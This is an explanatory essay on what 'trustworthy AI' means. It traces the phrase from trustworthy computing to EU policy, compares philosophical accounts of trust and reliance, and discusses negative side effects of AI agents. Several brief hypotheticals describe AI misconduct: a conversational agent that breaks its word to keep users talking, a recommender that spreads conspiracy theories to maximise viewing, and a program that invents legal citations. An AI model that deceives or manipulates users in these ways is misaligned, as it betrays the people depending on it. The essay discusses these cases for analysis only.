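# What "Trustworthy AI" Means: Trust, Side Effects, Harm, Bias and Explanation

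## Where the phrase "trustworthy AI" comes from

Governments, standards bodies, companies and researchers use the phrase "trustworthy AI" for artificial intelligence systems that people have good reason to depend on. It appears in legislation, corporate principles and research programmes. By most accounts, such a system should be accurate, secure, fair, careful with personal data and open to explanation, and someone should be answerable for what it does. The phrase spread after 2018, when an expert group advising the European Commission adopted it, but the ideas behind it are older. Engineers were already writing about trustworthy computer systems in the 1990s, and philosophers had long argued about trust between people. Much of the confusion around "trustworthy AI" comes from combining those two vocabularies.

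### AI systems and learned models

The *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), from the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, defines AI systems as human-designed systems that, given a complex goal, take in data about their surroundings, interpret it, and select the action that best serves the goal. Self-driving cars and programs that rank job applicants both fit this definition.

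The central component of most current AI systems is a learned model, a mathematical function whose details come from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer, as in older software. For example, to build a model that sorts photographs of moles into benign and malignant, developers collect thousands of photographs that dermatologists have already labelled. They start with a function containing millions of adjustable numbers, feed in a photograph and compare the output with the label. A training program then shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. After many repetitions, the developers freeze the numbers and test the model on photographs not used in training. The share it classifies correctly is its accuracy.

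This procedure doesn't require anyone to know why the numbers work. Because a machine produced the model, people may be unable to read it. In *Trustworthy AI*, Wing (2020) makes a rough comparison between a deep neural network, currently the most common type of learned model, and a complex structure of if-then-else statements that a human programmer would be unlikely ever to write. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, point out that nobody can stop such a network partway through a calculation and account for the value of every variable, or work out unaided what it will compute next. This is usually called opacity. Trade secrets can make it worse, but they aren't its main cause, because readers would be about as puzzled even if a company published every number in the model.

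So a model can be both accurate and opaque. This matters because an accuracy figure only covers cases that resemble the test. Wing cites two experiments on image classifiers. In one, researchers added graffiti to a stop sign and the classifier no longer labelled it a stop sign. In the other, they added noise to a picture of a benign skin lesion and the classifier labelled it malignant. When an opaque model makes such an error, an engineer can't look for a faulty line as they could with hand-written rules.

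### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Reliance is acting on the expectation that a person or thing will perform as before, and it involves no moral expectation. For example, a commuter relies on a bus that has always come on time. If the bus is late, she is annoyed and perhaps leaves earlier the next day.

Trust involves more than reliance. A patient who trusts her physician expects the right prescription, but she also expects the physician to act in her interest. Durán and Pozzi, who survey the philosophical literature, illustrate the difference with how people react to failure. Someone whose friend has given away a secret feels betrayed and can fairly demand an apology, while it would be odd to demand one from a light bulb. On their account, saying that we "trust" a car to start on a cold morning is a figure of speech for reliance. Philosophers disagree about what trust requires beyond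 reliance (the usual candidates are goodwill, commitment and responsibility) and about whether a machine could ever provide it.

Trust is an attitude a person has toward someone they depend on, and trustworthiness is the quality that makes that someone deserve it. A friend who would keep a secret is trustworthy even before anyone has confided in him.

Trust is an attitude held by one party and trustworthiness is a property of another, so either can exist without the other. Zholia Alemi practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification before a court found her guilty of fraud. Her patients very likely trusted her, and their mistake was not their fault, because they didn't know she was unqualified. People can also fail to trust someone who deserves it. The philosopher Miranda Fricker has written about people whose word others discount because of race, gender or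 class. A competent and honest witness may fail to convince a jury for that reason alone.

AI systems can contribute to both errors. Durán and Pozzi mention NarxCare, software widely used in the United States to score how likely a patient is to misuse pain medication. A high score may lead a physician to doubt a patient who is telling the truth. Conversely, Reinhardt (2022) observes in *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics* that people trust a virtual assistant more easily when it has a human-sounding voice, although the voice is no evidence of whether the assistant deserves trust. Similarly, a poll in which most users say they trust a product measures the users' attitudes, not whether the product deserves trust.

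### From trustworthy computing to trustworthy AI

The engineers' use of the word "trustworthy" draws heavily on the National Research Council's *Trust in Cyberspace* (1999). Two American defence agencies requested the study because power, banking, transport and communications had come to depend on computer networks that experts knew to be fragile. It defines a networked system as trustworthy if it does what is required despite disruptions in its environment, mistakes by users and operators, and hostile attacks, and "does not do other things". Washington Technology's *what does it all mean?* (1999), a glossary taken from the study, lists the components of trustworthiness as correctness, reliability, privacy, safety, survivability and security, and counts availability under security.

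This definition doesn't depend on anyone's attitude, so a network could satisfy it even if every user distrusted it. The committee also noticed that the market rewarded some components of trustworthiness poorly. Buyers can easily judge whether a system is reliable, so producers had responded to demand for reliability. Security had lagged because exposure to attack is hard to measure or even describe.

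In January 2002 Bill Gates made "Trustworthy Computing" Microsoft's highest priority. In a memo to staff, he named availability, security and privacy as its key aspects and set the goal of computing "as available, reliable and secure as electricity, water services and telephony". People rely on these services simply to work. Gates also had a commercial purpose, writing that new features would not matter unless customers trusted the software. He was describing both a property that engineers could build into software and an attitude that the company hoped to win from customers, and he assumed that the first would produce the second.

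The US National Science Foundation also funded this research, through a series of programmes that Wing traces from Trusted Computing in 2001 through Cyber Trust and Trustworthy Computing to Secure and Trustworthy Systems in 2011. The 1999 committee had thanked Wing as a reviewer, and her 2020 paper takes the list that grew out of two decades of this research and extends it to AI.

| Property | Question it raises | Origin |
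|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Does the system do the right thing? | Trustworthy computing |
| Safety | Does it avoid doing harm? | Trustworthy computing |
| Security | How open is it to attack? | Trustworthy computing |
| Privacy | Does it protect people's identity and data? | Trustworthy computing |
| Availability | Is it running when someone needs it? | Trustworthy computing |
| Usability | Can a person use it easily? | Trustworthy computing |
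| Accuracy | How well does it do on new data? | Added for AI |
| Robustness | How much does the outcome change when the input changes? | Added for AI |
| Fairness | Are the outcomes free of bias? | Added for AI |
| Accountability | Who or what is responsible for the outcome? | Added for AI |
| Transparency | Can an outsider see how the outcome came about? | Added for AI |
| Explainability | Can someone justify the outcome in terms that make sense to a person? | Added for AI |
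| Ethics | Did people gather the data ethically, and will they use the outcome ethically? | Added for AI |

Wing leaves the list open to properties "yet to be identified" and says that its entries overlap. They can also conflict. A developer might have to give up some accuracy to make a model fairer. Researchers also have several reasonable definitions of fairness, some of which are incompatible.

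The additions also meant that, by 2020, "trustworthy" described the people around a system as well as the system itself. An engineer can investigate reliability or robustness by studying the system, but inspecting the software won't show which person or organisation is responsible for it, or how people collected the data.

Even the properties that do belong to the system become harder to establish. For conventional software the strongest evidence is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program *M* has a property *P*, which computer scientists write as

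*M* ⊨ *P*

The proof covers every case at once: for all inputs, the program returns a positive number, or never locks up. Wing argues that for a learned model the statement must also mention data, both the data that developers used to build and test the model and the data it will meet later:

*D*, *M* ⊨ *P*

*D* is difficult to specify. The proof doesn't need to cover all possible data, because developers build a model to work only on the kinds of data that occur in the world. Someone therefore has to specify in advance what the unseen data will be like, and that specification may rest on the same assumptions that went into building the model. Wing suggests ways to avoid this circularity, such as checking the specification separately with statistical tools. She also concedes that some of the properties on her list, including transparency and ethics, may never have a formal definition, in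 which case nobody can prove that a system has them.

### How the phrase became policy

The phrase was already in political use when Wing's paper appeared. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, could not find out who coined it, but links its initial popularity to the draft that the European expert group published in December 2018.

*The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019), written by the group's coordinator, describes how that draft came about. The European Commission presented a strategy for AI in April 2018 and set up the group, with 52 members, in June. By then, governments, companies and charities were publishing so many sets of ethical principles that a firm selling across Europe could hardly tell which to follow. The Commission wanted a single framework, practical enough that signing up to it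 would not become mere public relations. The draft of 18 December drew more than 500 comments over six weeks, and some were irreconcilable, with readers finding the tone either too negative about AI or too optimistic. The group published its final text on 8 April 2019, and the Commission endorsed it the same day. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page, a trustworthy system is lawful, ethical and robust, and meets seven requirements.

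The draft called trustworthy AI "our north star" and argued, much as Gates had, that people will not take up AI unless they can trust it, so its economic and social benefits depend on making it worthy of trust. This argument combines an ethical demand that AI systems deserve trust with a prediction that people will use systems that do. The prediction could turn out to be false and the demand would still hold. The draft also defined "trust in AI" broadly, to include trust in the technology, in the laws and norms that govern it, or in the business and public governance models behind AI products.

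Critics objected immediately. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation that studies automated decision-making, titled its comment on the draft *'Trustworthy AI' is not an appropriate framework*. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher and member of the expert group, called the whole story "a marketing narrative invented by industry", though Freiman adds that Metzinger still thought the group's work was the best platform then available for further discussion. The prominence of uptake in the draft gives the charge some support, but it is a weaker reason to reject the requirements, since a demand for privacy or safety can be sound whatever the motives of those who made it.

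The phrase still made its way into law. The stated purpose of the EU's AI Act, which the European Parliament passed in March 2024, includes promoting the uptake of "human centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence". In *The trustification of AI*, Bareis searched the European regulatory texts for a definition of trust and found none. On this reading, AI counts as trustworthy because the EU has regulated it, which is close to circular. Bareis also objects to the Act's definition of an AI system as a machine-based system with some degree of autonomy that can influence "physical or virtual environments", because it leaves out social environments, where trust arises.

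### How loosely guidelines use "trust"

Other AI ethics guidelines treat trust much as the European texts do. Reinhardt gathered more than 120 sets of guidelines from companies, governments and research bodies, removed the duplicates, and read the roughly 100 that remained to see what they said about trust. Reinhardt acknowledges that the collection leans towards documents in English. The guidelines that discuss trust nearly always treat it as a good thing to build or increase. Only a few warn against trusting too much, which is strange given the case of Alemi's patients.

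The guidelines Reinhardt reviewed show little agreement on who should trust whom. The trusting party is sometimes the public, and in corporate guidelines it is usually the customer. Health guidelines add clinicians. The trusted party may be the technology, its developers, or AI researchers in their dealings with one another. The guidelines also differ on what makes AI trustworthy. Common principles include transparency, reliability, safety, accountability, privacy, fairness and human oversight, and one document includes women's economic empowerment, but no principle appears in all of them. Reinhardt concludes that "trustworthiness" risks becoming an umbrella term for everything people consider good, and so a buzzword that gives developers no guidance. The guidelines also rarely address what to do when principles conflict, as transparency and privacy do when they concern the same data.

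Reinhardt's other complaint concerns the difference between trust, which is an attitude, and trustworthiness, which is a property. Users may withhold trust even from a system built to the right principles, though many guidelines assume they will give it. More trust is also not always the right aim. Reinhardt points out that democracies rely on institutionalised distrust, in the form of checks and balances, and suggests that binding standards and compulsory audits might serve people better than appeals for trust. That seems right only if the standards test for something definite, which a list of every desirable quality does not provide.

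Anyone who wants to use the phrase precisely must decide what deserves trust: the learned model, the larger system around it, the company that sells it, or the rules that bind the company. They must also decide which effects a system must avoid to deserve it. The 1999 committee touched on this when it required that a system "not do other things". For a telephone network, those other things were mostly faults that an engineer would recognise. A program that ranks job applicants can run without a fault and still have effects its designers never considered part of its behaviour.

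## Whether an AI system can deserve trust or only be reliable

The phrase "trustworthy AI" most naturally describes the AI system itself, but this is also its most disputed use. An engineer or a company can deserve trust, but many philosophers deny that software can, however well it works. Freiman quotes Metzinger, the philosopher on the European expert group, who called the idea "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Others reply that this view of trust is too narrow. The dispute is mostly about what trust involves beyond reliance.

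### What trust adds to reliance

Immanuel Kant took his daily walk so regularly that his neighbours could use him as a clock. In 1986 the philosopher Annette Baier pointed out that if Kant had slept in one day, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have let them down. He had never agreed to be their clock and may not have known that he was one. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) uses her example to distinguish reliance from trust. Ten more years of punctual walks would have improved the neighbours' predictions, but they would still have had no reason to feel betrayed if he missed one.

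Katherine Hawley, another philosopher of trust, described trust as reliance "plus some extra factor". For Baier that factor is goodwill, which a patient expects of her physician on top of the right prescription. Karen Jones is more specific. In a definition that Durán and Pozzi quote, she says we expect the trusted person to be "directly and favorably moved by the thought that we are counting on her". So a trustworthy person has to notice that someone depends on her and treat this as a reason to act, and Kant did neither.

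Russell Hardin also looks at motives, but he thinks self-interest is enough. In his view, a trusted person considers the other party's interests because they want the relationship to continue. A village mechanic who lives off returning customers therefore has more reason to do honest repairs, even for people he dislikes, than a mechanic beside a motorway who will never see the driver again.

Hawley leaves motives out of her account of trust. On her account, which Nejati-Mehr and colleagues adopt, trusting a friend to do something means believing he is committed to doing it and counting on him to follow through. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI: responses to commentators*, retell her example of a colleague who brings extra sandwiches to work every day. The others in the office may come to rely on the sandwiches, but if he arrives without any one day, they can be disappointed but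 can't complain of betrayal, because he never committed to feeding them. If he had promised to bring lunch for a meeting, they could complain, whether he was generous or kept his promises grudgingly.

If any of these accounts leaves room for trustworthy software, it is probably Hawley's, because it rests on commitments rather than on states of mind such as goodwill or self-interest. Commitments are partly public. People acquire them by signing a contract, taking a job or making a promise, and others can often recognize them without knowing what the person feels.

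### Three systems to test the accounts on

It is easier to judge a definition of trustworthiness against particular systems. Three hypothetical ones bring out most of the differences:

- A guided weapon hits the coordinates that an operator enters, almost without fail, and does nothing else.
- A diagnostic program finds tumours in scans more accurately than most radiologists do. The company that owns it sells patients' records to advertisers without telling the patients.
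- A conversational agent, which is software that talks with a user and can also carry out tasks for her, promises to remind her about her medication every morning and never to bring up her divorce unless she does. It keeps both promises for a year.

If the extra factor is goodwill, none of these systems has it, at least on the usual view of software. Hardin's account also excludes the weapon and the diagnostic program, because neither has an interest in keeping a relationship going. The agent is a slightly harder case for his account, because the company that runs it does have such an interest. But a company can keep its users in ways that do them no good.

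On Hawley's account, the weapon and the diagnostic program do not qualify for trust because they have not committed to anything. The agent, however, produced the words of a promise, the user took them as a promise, and the agent acted accordingly. Whether it made a commitment depends on whether promising requires more than saying the right words in the right setting.

### The category-mistake argument

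A category mistake applies a word to a kind of thing that the word can't describe, as when someone asks how much Tuesday weighs. Critics of "trustworthy AI" think the phrase makes a mistake of this sort. Freiman traces their argument back to Baier, Hardin and Jones, who wrote in 1996 that trusting "is not an attitude that we can adopt toward machinery". Freiman regards a 2020 paper by the philosopher Mark Ryan as perhaps the most thorough version. Its steps are roughly these:

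1. To trust someone is to rely on them and also to expect the extra factor of them.
2. The extra factor is something like goodwill, commitment or moral responsibility.
3. AI systems have no motives, make no commitments and bear no responsibility.
4. People can therefore rely on AI systems but can't trust them, and a system can be reliable or unreliable but neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy.

If the critics' argument is sound, a program that invents legal citations is neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy. Durán and Pozzi compare this to a patient who neither trusts nor distrusts her physician to repair her car, because car repair was never the physician's job. According to the critics, everyone is in this position with every AI system.

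Ryan supports the second premise by reviewing the available accounts of trust. Affective accounts, such as those of Baier and Jones, require the trusted party to care about the person who trusts. Normative accounts require a party who ought to act as expected and whom others can blame for failing to. Software meets neither condition. Rational accounts consider only how likely the trusted party is to perform. Software can pass that test, but so can a person whose behaviour is merely predictable, and Ryan concludes that rational accounts describe reliance rather than trust. Philip Nickel, Maarten Franssen and Peter Kroes similarly argued in 2010 that such accounts can't explain why people feel betrayed, and not merely disappointed, when someone they trusted fails them.

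The critics thus argue that any account loose enough to include AI is no longer about trust. Ryan would drop the term "trustworthy AI" or replace it with "reliable AI."

Kelp and Simion object that the second premise comes close to assuming the conclusion. They think that doubts about trustworthy AI may simply come from theories such as Baier's. If so, the fact that many philosophers share these doubts is not independent evidence for them. They also question whether trust requires any risk of betrayal. The motto of the United States is "In God we trust", and a believer who thinks God is perfectly good sees no such risk. But the believer presumably trusts God because of God's goodwill, so the example is consistent with Baier's extra factor. Their objection to the second premise is stronger. Still, anyone who wants a broader definition has to preserve the difference between betrayal and disappointment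 or explain why it doesn't matter.

Other philosophers dispute the third premise. Georg Starke and colleagues argue that AI systems have agency in a weak sense. They draw on the sociologist Bruno Latour's example of the Berlin key, which its owner can't take out of the lock without locking the door. Because the key helps to make residents lock up, Starke and colleagues count it as an agent within that arrangement. They reason that an AI system can be an agent too, and that people can judge its "intentions" by its effects. Durán and Pozzi doubt that this is the kind of agency trust needs. They seem right, since nobody blames a Berlin key for anything, and so this sort of agency is too weak to provide the extra factor.

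The third premise describes AI systems as they are now, so it might also become false. AI developers already write about their systems in incompatible ways, and Nejati-Mehr and colleagues contrast two examples. Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models calls honesty a core part of Claude's ethical character and often discusses Claude as if it were a person. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues want to build a "Scientist AI" that has no agency, and they too want its honesty to make it safe. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues think that calling something honest, like trusting it, only makes sense if it is apt to treat that thing as a person. If so, Bengio's group can't build an AI that is both honest and without agency, and should talk about reliability instead. Anthropic's position is consistent, though that doesn't make it true, and Nejati-Mehr and colleagues take no side on whether an AI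 system could be a person.

### Whether the phrase shifts responsibility away from people

Someone could reject the category-mistake argument and still think it unwise to call AI systems trustworthy. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who thinks it unwise, predicted in 2018 that "malicious actors" would try to escape liability for their software by blaming its autonomy or consciousness. According to Freiman, calling AI trustworthy could help them because people who trust a system treat it as a moral agent. They then hold it responsible when something goes wrong, and the people who designed, audited and maintained it avoid scrutiny.

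Bryson doesn't accept complexity as an excuse for avoiding accountability. People already run complicated institutions that act with some autonomy, and keep them accountable by recording who did what and why. When an autonomous car crashes, its manufacturer is held accountable. She thinks any company that sells software, intelligent or not, should be too.

Matthew DeCamp and Jon Tilburt raise a different worry, about medicine. Some programs are more accurate than physicians at particular tasks. If patients learn to call this accuracy "trust", they may start to judge physicians by accuracy alone, and care less about the motives and judgement that made physicians worth trusting.

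These are predictions about the effects of a word, and confirming them would take evidence from courts and clinics. A legislature can make manufacturers liable whatever they call the product. Denying that AI can be trustworthy could also do harm. Kelp and Simion point out that AI systems now diagnose certain cancers much better than human doctors do, and that people who don't trust such systems may refuse to rely on them. They take this as a reason to want an account on which AI can be trustworthy, but it doesn't show that such an account is correct. A hospital could also try to persuade patients by showing them the error rates.

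Bryson's worry is most convincing for the diagnostic program. If a hospital advertises it as "trustworthy AI" because it is accurate, patients may well assume that the word also applies to how their records are handled. The advertisement would then draw attention away from the company's conduct, even though no one lied about the software.

Freiman shares much of the critics' worry but expects the phrase "trustworthy AI" to stay in use. Policymakers and companies already use it widely, and few will give it up because of a philosophical distinction. It may then be more useful to ask what the phrase could reasonably mean.

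### Trust as reliance without monitoring

Andrea Ferrario and colleagues agree that AI systems lack goodwill, but they distinguish trust from reliance by the behaviour of the person who relies on the system. Suppose a physician starts using a program that recommends treatments. At first she checks its recommendations against her own judgement and forms beliefs about how accurate it is. After many good results she considers it reliable and uses it, though she still looks out for errors. Ferrario and colleagues hold that when she eventually stops checking, she has moved from reliance to what they call simple trust, since "trust involves economising on monitoring".

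This definition is practical because it doesn't treat software as a person and because a researcher could measure trust by counting how often the physician checks.

Durán and Pozzi ask why reliance should require constant monitoring, since people often rely on things without monitoring them, such as the floor they stand on. Baier's example also counts against defining trust as reliance without monitoring. By that definition, Kant's neighbours would have trusted him once they stopped comparing him with a real clock, but Baier chose the example because they relied on Kant without trusting him.

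*Trustworthy AI*, a Cambridge University Press paper with the same title as Wing's, argues that on one interpretation of trust, cultivating trust in AI systems would be irresponsible because it promotes negligence about safety. If trusting a system means no longer checking it, trust is dangerous. The operator of the guided weapon should keep checking the coordinates no matter how often the weapon has hit them.

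The larger problem is that simple trust is a fact about the user, so it can't show whether a system deserves that trust. An operator, physician or chatbot user who stops checking a system has simple trust in it, whether they stopped for good reasons or out of laziness. Ferrario and colleagues also describe a fuller kind, paradigmatic trust, in which the user believes that the system is trustworthy as well. That belief needs its own grounds, either from seeing how the model works internally (transparency) or from a record of testing and scientific scrutiny (computational reliabilism).

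### Trust in people, by way of the system

Nickel, a critic of rational accounts, published a more positive proposal in 2022. He thinks that people trust when they hand over discretion, meaning a limited authority to settle some question. His proposal fits a physician who lets a program estimate which patients will need intensive care after surgery, a question she used to answer herself. She predicts that the program will work, and she also holds that it *ought* to work, because its makers built it for this task and she needs it to do it.

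When we expect that something ought to happen, we usually hold someone responsible for it. Nickel holds the designers and developers responsible, who have a moral obligation to make sure the program functions as it should, including with respect to shared values such as fairness. The program itself has no obligation, and the physician trusts its makers "through the AI application". This account keeps the moral side of trust and also answers Bryson's worry, because there is always a person to blame.

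But if the obligations and the blame all belong to people, it isn't obvious that anybody trusts the program. Durán and Pozzi press this point, and Nickel leaves the question open. Margit Sutrop had already argued in 2019 that talk of trust in AI is really about trust in the people and institutions that develop, deploy and use it. In her view, trust involves communication in both directions, since the trusted party conveys competence, goodwill and commitment to the person who trusts, while reliance goes in only one direction. Someone who "trusts" a bridge likewise trusts the people who built and maintain it. Sutrop allows an exception for human-like AI, which people could trust directly.

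Durán and Pozzi argue, against both Nickel and Sutrop, that engineers can't always foresee what a learned model will do. When a program misses a tumour for reasons nobody could have known, it is hard to say who betrayed the patient's trust. Engineers can still be to blame, though, because even when they can't predict how a program will behave, they can decide how much to test it, what to tell hospitals about its limits, and whether to release it.

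A harder problem is that a system usually has many people behind it. The engineers who trained the diagnostic program may have been scrupulous while the executives sold the records, and the hospital that bought the program may or may not have known this. On Sutrop's view, each of these parties deserves a different degree of trust, so there is no single answer to whether the program is trustworthy.

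Song (2023), in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, combines the two sides by treating an AI system as part of a network and requiring that the technology be reliable and the other agents involved be trustworthy. The accurate diagnostic program fails this test because of the company that owns it. That seems the right result, but Kelp and Simion raise a good objection. A network can treat some group unjustly, as in systemic racism, even if everyone in it means well and every machine works. Such a network would still meet Song's conditions for trustworthiness, so she may need a further condition on what the network does to people.

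### Obligations that come from a function

Kelp and Simion think that an AI system can be trustworthy in its own right. They start from a general definition of being trustworthy as being disposed to meet one's obligations. A father is trustworthy about collecting his children from school if he is disposed to meet his obligation to collect them. The definition doesn't include affection or any other motive.

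It is difficult to explain how a machine can have obligations. On this account, they come from its function. Because a human heart has the function of pumping blood, there are facts about how it *should* work. It should beat at a certain rate and, when connected to arteries and veins in the usual way, pump blood. An AI system gets a function from its designers' intentions. It can also get one from history, if earlier systems of its type did something useful and this helps to explain why people still make them. When the two conflict, history takes priority. A cancer program that its designers built to ignore common tumours would therefore be malfunctioning even though it followed its design. A system is more trustworthy the more strongly it is disposed to work as its function requires.

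This fits how people ordinarily talk. A driver might say that she trusts her own well-maintained car and distrusts her neighbour's, which hasn't passed a safety test in years. According to Kelp and Simion, she is right, but Ryan would have to say that she misdescribes her own attitude.

Dong-yong Choi argues that it doesn't follow from an AI system's having a function that the system is obliged to do anything. Kelp and Simion reply that a satellite navigation device that nobody ever installs in a car violates no obligation by failing to guide anyone, because function only determines what a thing should do when it works normally in normal conditions. This clarifies their view but doesn't show that functions create obligations. An irregular heart doesn't work as hearts should, but it owes its owner nothing and hasn't wronged her.

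Nejati-Mehr and colleagues expressed the same doubt in 2026. They are "not convinced" that a tool can fulfil norms in the sense of having the commitments and obligations that would ground trustworthiness. They raise this only briefly, in a footnote, so Choi's objection remains the fuller one. They also concede that if the functional account succeeds, their concept of honesty could apply even to systems without agency.

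Kelp and Simion also reply with Hawley's sandwich example, in which office workers may predict that their colleague will bring lunch, but no norm entitles them to demand it. Kelp and Simion suggest that trust, unlike mere reliance, involves such an entitlement. They conclude that AI may be able to betray people after all, since norms of function entitle users to expect an AI system to work. However, a driver can be entitled to a working car and still direct her complaint to the manufacturer rather than the car. Nickel also accepts the entitlement, and he can explain it without attributing obligations to the machine.

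J. Adam Carter and Rune Nyrup raised a different objection, about harmful functions. The function of YouTube's recommender system, which suggests videos to viewers, is to keep people watching. It might do this perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories, and on Kelp and Simion's account it would then be fully trustworthy. Kelp and Simion accept part of this. They say that the recommender is trustworthy *at keeping people watching*, but that this doesn't show whether it is trustworthy in other ways. They compare it to a gang member who promptly carries out the murders his boss orders. He is a trustworthy gang member, although what he does is abhorrent. In their view, moral norms apply to how people use a recommender, and whether they use it at all, but don't affect how trustworthy it is.

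This is consistent, but it makes the word much less useful to policymakers. A regulator who asks for trustworthy AI wants systems that people would be right to depend on, and a gang member who is trustworthy in this sense is no help to his victims. Nyrup would base a system's obligations on the norms that *should* govern the social practice it takes part in. Kelp and Simion answer that machines replaced factory workers without becoming subject to moral norms. That is a fair point about a factory press, but perhaps less so about software that gives medical advice.

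### Where the accounts lead to different verdicts

The entries below are inferences from each account, and the philosophers concerned might dispute some of them.

| Account | Precise weapon | Accurate diagnostic program whose owner sells records | Agent that keeps its promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodwill (Baier, Jones) | Can't be trustworthy | Program can't be; owner shows patients no goodwill | Can't be, unless it cares about the user |
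| Interest in the relationship (Hardin) | Can't be trustworthy | Program can't be; owner puts its own profit first | Can't be; the interest is the company's |
| Commitment (Hawley) | Can't be trustworthy | Program can't be; owner breaks a commitment to patients | Trustworthy if it can commit itself |
| Category mistake (Ryan) | Only reliable | Only reliable | Only reliable |
| Unmonitored reliance (Ferrario and colleagues) | Trusted once the operator stops checking | Trusted once the physician stops checking | Trusted once the user stops checking |
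| Discretion (Nickel) | Operator can trust its designers to have made it work | Trust in the diagnosis deserved; trust over records not | Company has to see that the promises hold |
| People behind the system (Sutrop) | Depends on who makes and uses it | Owner doesn't deserve trust | Depends on the company, unless the agent is human-like |
| Network (Song) | Depends on who makes and uses it | Not trustworthy | Depends on the company |
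| Function (Kelp and Simion) | Trustworthy as a weapon | Trustworthy as a diagnostic tool | Trustworthy if keeping promises is part of its function |

Much of the disagreement about the weapon disappears once we specify who is trusting it. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which an accountant promises her boss that she will lie to the auditors, and does. By lying, she keeps faith with her boss but betrays the auditors. Likewise, the weapon does what its operator expects, but people near the target have every reason to fear it. "Trustworthy as a weapon" accurately describes the operator's position but ignores theirs. A claim that a system is trustworthy should therefore specify for whom and for what, and public documents about trustworthy AI should take into account people who never chose to use the system.

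The accounts disagree about what to assess in the case of the diagnostic program. Kelp and Simion assess only the program and find it excellent, while Song and Sutrop also assess the people around it and find that the company falls short. On Nickel's account, the physician can trust the diagnosis while the patient distrusts the company with her records. Assessing the program alone is more useful for someone choosing between two programs to read scans. But the accounts that include the company describe the patient's situation better, because she can't have her scan read without handing over her data.

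The conversational agent is the hardest of the three. A year of kept promises is good evidence that the agent is reliable, but it can't show that the agent has any commitment. The same holds for people. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues describe a swindler who spends a long time helping her victim and speaking to him cooperatively because she plans to take his money later. Her help gives him some reason to trust her, but her plan gives him a stronger reason not to.

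On the functional account, a promise has little bearing on what an agent is obliged to do. If the company built the agent to keep users talking, and similar agents survive in the market because they do, then it is obliged to keep them talking. An agent that broke its word whenever this prolonged the conversation would count as trustworthy in that respect, though most users would call it untrustworthy. Kelp and Simion could answer that keeping promises is part of the function of any good conversational agent, but they would have to show this for each type of agent.

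The promise matters on Hawley's account, but what it takes to make one is an open question. It seems to require some understanding of what one has promised and some control over whether one does it, though not affection, since people make binding promises to strangers. Present agents may have a fair amount of that understanding, but they have much less control. A company can change an agent's instructions overnight, delete its record of the conversation or withdraw it from sale, and the user's reminders will then stop, regardless of what the agent told her. As long as this is so, the promise is more plausibly the company's, and the company owes her an explanation when it is broken.

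## Side effects: which results are unwanted, and by whom

People expect an AI system to do its task without causing trouble, whether they trust the system itself or the company behind it. No machine could literally meet the 1999 committee's requirement that it "not do other things". A delivery van, for example, wears down the road and wakes the neighbours, but nobody calls it defective for that. People object only to unwanted results, and they don't always agree on which results are unwanted.

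A side effect is a result of a system's operation that isn't part of its task. A robot vacuum cleaner's task is to remove dirt from the floor, so its noise and the scratches it leaves on furniture are side effects. Some side effects are harmless or even useful, but researchers mostly study negative ones. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) defines these as undesired effects of an agent's actions that occur in addition to the intended ones. In this literature, an agent is any system that chooses its own actions to reach a goal. The paper's definition of negative side effects doesn't specify who has to find them undesired.

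### Three meanings of "unwanted"

A result can be unwanted in at least three senses:

- It is outside the objective, meaning that the goal the designers wrote into the system doesn't mention it.
- It is unintended, meaning that the designers weren't aiming at it.
- It is unwelcome, meaning that the people it affects would rather it didn't happen.

Often a side effect is missing from the system's objective, unintended by its designers and unwanted by the person it affects. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a self-driving car whose designers carefully tested that it yields to pedestrians and obeys traffic rules. On the road, it drives through a puddle without slowing down and soaks someone on the pavement. The car's objective covers travel time but not whether pedestrians stay dry, nobody at the company wanted to soak anyone, and the pedestrian is annoyed.

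| Result | Outside the objective? | Unintended? | Unwelcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A self-driving car soaks a pedestrian | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A cleaning robot's night rounds drive the mice out of an office | Yes | Yes | No |
| A self-driving car waits behind a seagull | No | Yes | Yes |
| A video service that maximises viewing time keeps a teenager up until three | No | Disputable | Often |

Self-driving cars in Boston, programmed not to run into obstacles, stopped for seagulls that wouldn't move. Their objective required them to stop, but no designer had meant the cars to wait for seagulls. Engineers later added the information that a car can edge forward to startle the bird.

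Engineers have good reason to look for results that the objective leaves out, because the omission often explains the system's behavior. Whether a result was intended matters when assigning blame. People who are deciding whether to depend on a system, or who live near one, mostly care whether its effects are welcome.

### Effects that designers foresee but don't intend

"Unintended" can mean that the makers of a product didn't foresee a result or that they didn't aim for it. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor. The problem came to light only after the machines had gone on sale in Asia, so the makers could say that they hadn't foreseen it. A car company that has read a hundred complaints about its cars splashing people with puddle water can say only that splashing people isn't its aim.

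Moral philosophers have long argued about this second excuse under the name of double effect. Thomas Aquinas held in the thirteenth century that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence if he intends to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. Later writers held that someone may cause a bad effect they foresee if the act isn't wrong in itself, they aim only at the good effect, the bad effect isn't their means to the good one, and the good is important enough to justify the bad. The usual example is a pair of bomber pilots. One destroys a weapons factory, knowing that some people who live nearby will die. The other bombs the same people to terrorise the rest of the country. If everyone survived, the first pilot's plan would still succeed, but the second pilot's would fail because it depends on the deaths.

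The car company passes the intention part of the test, because the car would arrive just as quickly if every pedestrian stayed dry. It probably fails on proportion, because saving a few seconds of travel time doesn't justify soaking a stranger. In 1977 the philosopher Michael Walzer added the condition that people who foresee a harm must try to reduce it, even at some disadvantage to themselves. The company fails this condition too, because slowing down would delay the car by only a few seconds. So a known side effect can be excusable, but not just because it was unintended.

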